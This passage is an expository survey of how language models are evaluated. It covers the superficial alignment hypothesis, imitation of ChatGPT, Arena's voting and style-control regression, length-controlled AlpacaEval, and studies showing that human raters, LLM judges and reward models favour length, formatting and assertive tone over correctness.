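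The main objection is that many skills need much more training than a change of format does. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that accuracy on mathematics, coding and other tasks rose roughly as a power of the number of training examples. Under such a law, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so the model does not stop improving early on.

The same paper compared a version of Llama-3-8B tuned on about 1,000 general chat examples from *LIMA* with one tuned on about 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The chat-tuned model got 14.7% of GSM8K problems right and the mathematics-tuned model 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the chat-tuned model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-tuned model's 0.24%. GPT-4o used *LIMA*'s prompt, so evaluations of that kind could have made a small chat dataset look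 sufficient when it wasn't. On questions that require combining several facts, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

Part of this dispute is about words, since *LIMA* never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that can be tested. The complexity of a task, at a chosen level of performance, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. In symbols,

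C(T at level δ, given model θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program contains the prompt, training data or weight changes that have to be added to the model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one given a pretrained model.

Some levels of performance require only very short programs. Unmodified, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a paragraph of plain text, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Higher levels can require far longer programs. The smaller SmolLM3 reached its best score on the test only with a program of around 6 gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B needed almost no additional information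 to perform near their best.

This definition largely reconciles the two sides. A little training, or a good prompt, gets a surprising amount out of a base model, though the last improvements can still take much more training. But the definition also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on how long a "short" program may be, and they can only find upper bounds, because no procedure can calculate the length of the shortest possible program. A short program can also change more than style. A few hundred bytes that take a model from failing most mathematics problems to solving most of them have changed something users care about a great deal.

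### Models trained to imitate ChatGPT

In early 2023, several open models appeared to come close to ChatGPT after cheap training on its outputs. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether they really had. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of text from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and a public set of ChatGPT's answers.

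Seventy-one crowdworkers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. Three workers judged each pair of anonymous replies, choosing the better one or declaring a tie, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

On benchmarks, however, more imitation data brought little or no improvement in general knowledge, coding or mathematics, and sometimes lowered scores. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, LLaMA-13B scored 20% before imitation training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Some of that drop may be due to answer format, because the test requires an exact match. Format may also explain some of the gain in the team's most successful training run, in which 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs written by ChatGPT raised the score to 27%. It is a less plausible explanation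 for the lack of progress on the other tests, which included answering multiple-choice questions and writing working code. The later conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added a summarization test on which broad imitation helped slightly.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. The researchers compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's, and used a second set of ChatGPT replies to the same prompts as an upper limit for similarity.

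| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's replies | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The crowdworkers understandably missed the difference in accuracy, because they had to judge overall quality without a list of correct answers, and most had neither the expertise nor the time to check. In one example, a user asked how one machine learning algorithm improves on another. The imitation model gave an overview, a list and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT did, but everything in its answer was wrong. The researchers had also removed coding prompts, reasonably, because crowdworkers could not review them reliably, but this excluded a type of task on which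 the imitation models were weak. Ratings from GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, showed the same trends as the workers' ratings, so using a stronger judge did not solve the problem.

The ratings did reflect some real improvements. The imitation models stayed on task far better than their base models, as users would want. When the researchers trained larger base models on the same data, the crowdworkers' ratings rose along with the benchmark scores. All of these models had learned to sound like ChatGPT, which may have made differences in ability easier to notice.

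The study also leaves open whether imitation can transfer more than style. Its data were mostly finished answers to miscellaneous requests, and its base models were weak by current standards. Developers have since trained small models on stronger models' long chains of reasoning. In Yang's tests, an 8B Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 answered 66% of science and mathematics questions correctly, compared with 54% for the Llama-3.1-8B base model.

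A reader could not have distinguished these two kinds of imitation by tone alone. In the 2023 study, tone had reached ChatGPT's level after 20 million tokens, when most of the training was still to come and the gap in factual knowledge remained. An assistant-like tone is good evidence that a model's output is an attempt to answer the request, but not of how good the answer is.

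## Public votes and the statistical correction for style

The crowdworkers who overrated the imitation models judged answers to questions that researchers had chosen. Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so they at least know what they want. Because the models are anonymous, a company's reputation can't influence the votes.

But Arena's votes are observational evidence. Nobody decides in advance how long or how cheerful each reply will be. If models that write long answers win more often, voters may like length, or those models may simply give better answers. Arena's operators try to separate the two with a statistical correction called style control. (The next section covers experiments that vary style directly.)

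### Arena in late 2026

A visitor who has read both answers can continue the conversation or vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 Arena's filters removed about 10% of votes because they came from heavily repeated prompts, and just under 4% because the user had tried to find out which model was answering.

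The text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November draws on 9.2 million votes and covers 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,512 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,507.

These scores are Bradley–Terry scores stretched onto the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

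P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon therefore gives it an expected win rate of 51%, if a tie counts as half a win. The first-place model's 34-point lead over the fifteenth gives it an expected win rate of 55%. Differences near the top are real but small, and a user who switched from the fifteenth model to the first might not notice. The gaps matter more further down the ranking. Carbon should beat Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, about 78% of the time.

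Many of the small gaps are also within the margin of error. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, listed the leading models in early August with margins of ±4 to ±6 points. The first model had 1,509 ± 6 points and the third had 1,502 ± 4. Those ranges overlap, so the third model might have been the best. Arena now shows this uncertainty by listing the best and worst rank each model could have, given the margins of all the models.

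Even a precise ranking of users' preferences may not match a ranking based on what they do with a model's output. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer jobs. It uses signals such as whether users download the files a model produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 was first for agents but eighth for text, while Gemini 4 Argon was second for text and eleventh for agents. The two rankings cover different jobs as well as using different measures, so style can't fully explain the gap.

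### Style control

In August 2024 the research organization LMSYS, which then ran the site, tried to explain two puzzling results. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and the Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* tested whether length and formatting were responsible by adding them to the Bradley–Terry regression:

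P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s))

s = γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

As before, a and b are the models' scores. The four z terms are the differences between the two replies in length, lists, headers and bold text. Each coefficient γ measures how strongly votes are associated with that difference. If the two replies have the same style, s is zero and the formula is the ordinary one.

Each difference is relative to the total:

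z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, a relative difference of 20/1,020, or 0.02. Replies of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but their relative difference is 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the relative differences so that the coefficients could be compared.

The regression can estimate the scores and the coefficients together because the length of a model's replies varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose model A tends to beat model B when A's reply is longer and lose when it is shorter. The regression will attribute part of A's success to length, and A's score will fall if its replies are usually long.

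LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. If two models are equally strong and model A's reply is one unit longer on the rescaled measure, a coefficient of 0.25 adds 0.25 to A's log-odds of winning. Its odds become e^0.25, or 1.28 to 1, which is a win rate of 56%. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points, so the advantage is about 43 points. That is more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026, although the coefficient comes from 2024 votes and later models may differ less in length.

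The effect on the 2024 ranking was uneven. The table shows ranks with ties, so four of these models started in sixth place.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

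(The post's summary describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially. In its own figures the model stays sixth overall and rises only from fourth to third on hard prompts.)

The style correction supported the suspicion about GPT-4o mini, which fell from fourth to eleventh on hard prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first on the same prompts. But ChatGPT-4o-latest kept first place in both rankings, so length and formatting can't explain its lead.

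Arena's default text ranking now includes style control, and so do the November 2026 scores. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because such features are easy to add to it.

### Enthusiasm and waiting time

By 2025 Arena's team had noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive, which the original four features could not capture. In April, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added each reply's emoji count and tone to the features. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages.

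Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Oddly, even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The team thinks this is probably because some users ask a model to insult them, in which case a harsh reply follows their instructions well.

These raw win rates include any differences in length or quality that go with tone. In the full regression, the tone coefficients were 0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative, all much smaller in magnitude than the 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was almost zero. Adding the new features still lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7.

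Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built a rival ranking in which the votes come from ordinary use. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), registered users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison between that model's next reply and another model's, with the names hidden. Users can decline before they see either reply.

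Length mattered here too. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other reply won 20% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time together, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

Some OpenAI models, including o3, did not consistently format their replies when Scale AI called them through the API. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, so its uncorrected rank partly reflected how the site ran the model.

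Unexpectedly, users tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but the report also allows for an unmeasured cause. An obvious candidate is the long chain of reasoning that some models produce before they answer, which takes time and can improve the answer. Users might then choose the slower reply because it is better.

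### The same correction for an LLM judge

LLM judges can have the same preference for length, and the same kind of regression can adjust for it. AlpacaEval, the test that Hewitt and colleagues used for their win rates, has a fixed set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each reply from the tested model against a baseline reply, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The tested model's score is its average chance of winning.

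*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that that score was easy to raise. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary replies when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a regression with three parts. One represents the model, one the difficulty of the instruction and one the difference in length:

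length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the difference)

The tanh function levels off, so the difference between a long reply and a very long one has little effect. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the judge would prefer the model if its replies were as long as the baseline's. After the correction, the concise version scored 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%, so the instruction about length still made a difference, but a much smaller one.

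The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, so with this number of models it could be due to chance.

The higher correlation shows that correcting for length made the judge's verdicts more like those of Arena's voters. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still rewarded length. Since removing the length effect from the judge's verdicts nevertheless improved the match, the judge had probably been rewarding length more than the voters did, or in different cases. The result doesn't show that the voters were right, or that length should have no effect on a verdict.

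Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" and note that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to facts. A correlation of 0.98 between two measures of perceived helpfulness therefore does not show how well either one tracks task success.

### What the correction removes and what it misses

The main objection to style control is that length can be part of quality. Suppose that voters care only about whether an answer is right, and that replies that work through a problem step by step are longer and more often right. Longer replies will then tend to win, so the regression will give length a positive coefficient even though no voter cares about length. Style control will therefore lower a model's score for always showing its working.

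LMSYS acknowledged this possibility, giving step-by-step reasoning as an example. Its coefficients also show how easily a regression can attribute one feature's effect to another. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the regression included only formatting, but fell to 0.031 when length was added. Most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the tendency of replies with lists to be longer. Part of the length coefficient of 0.249 may similarly reflect completeness, worked examples or correctness, none of which are in the regression.

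Scale AI's ranking probably overcorrects for loading time. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. The correction lowers the scores of slow models because slow replies won more often, not because users dislike waiting. If those replies won because extra reasoning had improved them, the correction penalized the improvement.

Dubois and colleagues built an extreme case by cutting GPT-4's replies down to a few characters, except where the full reply was much better than the baseline's and about the same length. This nearly useless set of replies had an ordinary score of 3.7% but a length-controlled score of 25.9%, because the regression attributed the failures to shortness and then predicted how the model would do with replies of normal length. Such a correction can overrate replies that are short because something is missing.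 A penalty on large length effects reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

The corrected and uncorrected rankings are most useful side by side. A model that ranks the same in both probably doesn't owe its place to length or formatting. If a model drops after the correction, as Grok-2 mini did by twelve places, its style and votes are connected, but someone would have to read the replies to find out whether the extra length was padding.

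The correction can also remove too little, because a regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. The 2024 version did not measure enthusiasm, and the 2025 version still did not measure flattery, expressed confidence or offers of further help. These features can still affect the scores, although adjusting for length or tone may remove part of their effect.

Arena's changelog describes two more biases that were found only when someone looked for them. In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias when it began counting the votes in May.

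A single set of style coefficients may not suit every kind of request. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects in its ranking of models that search the web, and it returned that ranking to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula while it studied the difference.

Finally, style control does not correct for errors that leave the style unchanged. The two warm quiz replies, one naming Canberra and the other Sydney, have the same length, formatting and tone, so style control makes no adjustment between them.

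### Voters became harder to please

Voters' standards change over time, but the corrections so far treat voters as fixed and look for bias in what they prefer. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models that had not changed during that time, such as open-weight models and dated versions that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised not to change. They compared each pair of models' results only with the same pair's results at other dates.

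For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, which was rapid given the overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, one in 2023 and one in 2024. The share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues checked several explanations other than a change in the voters.

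- **Harder questions.** After controls for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompt and for the length of the conversation, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. For easy English prompts it was 1.30.
- **Different people.** Among voters active for at least a month, the rise for the same voter was 1.90 points a month. (The study identified voters by network address, which may cover more than one person.)
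- **Changes to the site.** The rise continued within the periods between changes to the voting page.

Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. The chance that they rejected both answers on their first recorded vote rose by 1.25 points for each month later that they joined. They had presumably used better models elsewhere, though the data don't record this. The votes also don't show whether these voters expected more or had learned to spot more flaws.

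Relative judgments were much steadier. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time in both January and August. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell at first, but the votes from those months were few and covered a small set of models.

Approval rates from different dates are not comparable. Seventeen of the eighteen unchanged models with the most votes showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, which their developers could easily have mistaken for a sign that something had broken. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though models improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023.

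Chen and colleagues also corrected for the drift with a fairly simple method. For each model, they estimated the month's drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that collects its own ratings could do something similar by keeping an old, unchanged model in the comparison.

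Rising standards can change a ranking's scores without changing its order. Suppose two models stay the same and the stronger one always wins two thirds of the decisive votes, but the share of votes that are decisive falls from 64% to 50%. If each remaining vote counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model's expected score falls from 0.61 to 0.58, and its lead shrinks from about 75 Elo points to 58.

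Stable relative judgments suggest that voters are consistent, but voters who always favored the longer answer would also produce a stable ranking, so stability isn't evidence of accuracy. The data end in August 2024, before most current models existed, so it is unknown whether standards have kept rising at the same pace.

### Differences among voters

A public ranking combines the votes of people who want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times in an early public dataset, and compared each user's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings but 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, which is close to what a random order would give.

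The second figure probably reflects too little data, rather than showing that the public ranking is useless to a typical user. These users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and the dataset covers 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six comparisons per user. Even someone with average tastes would produce a noisy ranking from so few votes. The Bradley–Terry calculation is especially unstable here, since a model that wins all of its few comparisons has no finite best-fitting score. Both methods used the same votes, and noise explains the gap between their results at least as well as the interpretation Gârbacea and colleagues give, that Bradley–Terry scores are more sensitive to individual taste.

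There is better evidence that some of the differences between users' rankings are systematic. Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics users asked about and the way they wrote helped predict their rankings, which would not happen if people voted at random. Users with different work and habits seem to favor different models, although the study can't show how large the differences are once the noise is removed.

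The mix of prompts also affects how models rank. When Scale AI compared the same Claude models with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. Most prompts in its data needed no more than a high school or undergraduate education to answer, so the reasoning versions gained little in the overall ranking.

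## Controlled experiments: verdicts when style and substance conflict

A regression on public votes estimates the effect of style from replies that also differ in content. Experimenters can control both. Some keep the content fixed and vary the style, so any change in the verdict comes from the style. Others pair a good reply in a plain style with a bad reply in an attractive one and record which wins.

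In principle this gives causal evidence that votes can't. In practice it is hard to change a reply's style and nothing else.

### Confident errors and human raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive manner hides factual errors. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and another to respond in a cautious, uncertain manner. Crowdworkers, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked which replies contained errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the 1,500 replies themselves to estimate the true error rates.

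| Hidden instruction | Replies with factual errors, according to the researchers | Replies with factual errors, according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Be assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

The crowdworkers flagged errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious replies, about a fifth of that rate in ordinary replies and less than a tenth in assertive ones. Complex language did not hide errors in the same way.

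The instructions changed the content of the replies as well as their tone. The cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But that can't explain the result, since the assertive replies had the most errors and the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The exact rates are less certain, because the researchers checked only about 60 replies per instruction and knew the hypothesis.

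Other crowdworkers rated the replies' overall quality, and these ratings correlated with how assertive the replies seemed (0.68). The cautious replies got the lowest ratings, but this may have been because of refusals rather than caution itself. The cautious instruction raised the share of replies that refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%, and in an earlier part of the study refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other kind of error, and much more than factual errors did. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which LLM judges marked down expressions of uncertainty and humans did not.

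Asking raters about accuracy separately is only a partial remedy, because a bad general impression of a reply can still affect how they judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

### Errors, brevity and bad grammar

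For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, deliberately varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English. They corrected answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed their instructions. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

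Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared every pair of versions in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. The study's experts, twenty people with advanced degrees from English-speaking countries, judged a sample of 200. The table shows some of the resulting Elo ratings, which started at 1,000 for every version.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
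| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowdworkers rated the long answer with major errors 55 Elo points above the short correct one, an expected win rate of 58%. The experts and both LLM judges rated the short correct answer higher. But GPT-4 preferred an answer with several minor errors to the short correct one, and it rated even an answer with major errors above one with bad grammar. The experts penalized bad grammar much less than GPT-4 did.

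The crowdworkers' ratings are all close to 1,000, and their agreement with the experts was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So the ratings may reflect hurried reading as much as a preference for longer answers. Length was also partly a matter of substance here, since a 50-word answer usually leaves something out, and the LLM judges had instructions to consider the level of detail.

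Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4 became significantly better at ranking the answers by accuracy, but the crowdworkers did not.

### LLM judges and replies that miss the point

A reply can also be attractive and accurate but fail to do what the user asked. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar to test whether language models notice this when they judge replies. It has 419 pairs of replies, and only one reply in each pair follows the instruction. They adapted 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference data. In the other 319, the "adversarial" pairs, the wrong reply tends to look better.

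In one adversarial pair, the user asks, "What happened on October 1, 2017 in Catalonia?" The right reply is "There was an independence referendum." The other reply is a fluent paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement that never mentions the referendum.

For many of the adversarial pairs, the team used a strong model's answer to a similar request as the wrong answer. In one pair, a user asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The correct answer is "96", while the wrong one explains how to calculate the surface area of any cube. The team then kept only the pairs that ChatGPT usually got wrong and checked each one by hand.

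| Judge | Accuracy on natural pairs | Accuracy on adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Two human experts (rate of agreement) | 90% | 95% |

GPT-4 erred partly because the simple prompt gave no criteria for choosing the better reply. Adding a few rules, chiefly to put following the instruction first, raised its accuracy on adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. When GPT-4 also had to explain its reasoning before the verdict, accuracy fell to 76.6%, because it often favored the more polished reply in its explanations.

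Small judges still make many errors on these pairs. *VERA* (2026) reports that its new training method brought an 8B judge to 65.0% on the adversarial pairs and a 14B judge to 70.2%, both below GPT-4's 2023 score with the simple prompt. These figures are weak evidence of how the largest current models would do.

A broader test, JudgeBiasBench, includes much stronger judges. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a judge's errors, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36, from its biases, such as accepting a false statement because it begins with "Undoubtedly". To isolate biases, the team started with pairs of replies that people had already compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a feature such as assertiveness to the worse reply and removed it from the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reassessed the pairs, and the team dropped those where its verdict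 no longer matched the original human preference.

Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is

rate = verdicts that were right before the rewrite and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before it

The table gives the rate for some of the 18 judges. The overall figure also covers other biases, such as gender and racial bias.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Sycophancy | Overall |
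|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 39.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 12.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% | 23.3% |

One of the two reward models was twice as easy to mislead as the other. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed this, because the models had nearly the same accuracy on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%.

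But the measure makes strong judges look worse than they are, because it doesn't count verdicts that change from wrong to right. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. Much of the stronger judge's apparent bias may be inconsistency on close pairs.

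Style still affects strong judges, though. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that LLM judges evaluated scientific ideas differently when only the presentation changed.

### Formatting and reward models

Formatting is one of the few features that an experimenter can remove while leaving the rest of a reply almost unchanged. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took replies that contained a feature such as bold text, removed it and had models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. A model unaffected by the feature would choose the version with it 50% of the time.

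| Model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%. Training against known biases can therefore make an unexamined one worse.

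Choosing the formatted version can be reasonable, since bold text can make the same words easier to scan and a link may give the reader a source. These pairs show that formatting affects a model's choice when the replies are otherwise similar, but not how large a flaw in content it can outweigh. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer worse content, but they don't report how common this was.

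People seem to like formatting too, but less strongly than GPT-4 does. In about 50,000 Arena votes, 7.6% of winning replies and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold text. When GPT-4 was the judge on AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. These replies also differed in content, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A reward model can learn to prefer a stylistic feature from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing the feature from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the preferred reply had the feature and the rejected reply was the same text without it.

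| Share of added pairs | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The whole dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs or fewer. The added pairs are probably so effective because formatting is the only reason to prefer one reply over the other. In ordinary preference data, a winning formatted reply usually differs from the losing one in other ways too. The experiment shows that a reward model can easily learn to prefer formatting, and that a developer who checks a random sample of the data could easily miss the pairs responsible.

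### When the plainer reply is right

*RM-Bench* (2024) sets formatting and detail against correctness. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect reply, and each reply comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains how the nine pairings of a correct reply with an incorrect one fall into three levels of difficulty.

| | Wrong reply is concise | Wrong reply is detailed | Wrong reply is detailed and formatted |
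|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reply is concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Correct reply is detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Correct reply is detailed and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

*RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong reply. Newer results look similar on average but vary widely by subject. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on these hard pairings and found an average accuracy of 52.5%. Accuracy was 85% on safety questions but below the 50% expected by chance in mathematics (41%), coding (32%) and general chat (26%).

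The same team built a test from real replies, which avoids the problems of rewriting. From a public set of Arena votes, they selected 1,000 pairs in which the voter chose the shorter reply and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. The five reward models agreed with the voter in only 32.8% of these pairs on average, ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

These pairs are good evidence that voters don't always choose the longer reply. They are weaker evidence that the reward models were wrong, because each pair records one person's vote and the team kept only pairs where that person chose the shorter reply. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters would prefer the longer reply in each pair. A reward model that always predicted the majority's preference would be right about most voters, but it would score zero on this test because the test includes only votes from the other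 40.

BiasReducer itself is a way to edit a reward model without retraining it. The reward model represents a reply as a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score as a weighted sum of them, with weights w. BiasReducer estimates a direction, C, in which h tends to move as replies become longer, say, or more confident. It then removes some of the weight in that direction:

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

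The edit has no effect when λ is 0, and when λ is 1, moving h in the direction C no longer affects the score. The best version of the method, which combines several such edits, raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard *RM-Bench* pairings, from 32.8% to 50.8% on the Arena pairs, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on the style tests from JudgeBiasBench.

The gains suggest that reliance on style caused some of the original mistakes. But in all three tests the style favors the wrong reply, so a reward model could also improve by learning to penalize that style. One that always chose the shorter reply would get every Arena pair right. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by limiting how much each edit could reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data. The easy and normal pairings in *RM-Bench* offer another check, since a reward model that scores content should do well on all nine pairings.

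### Length and information

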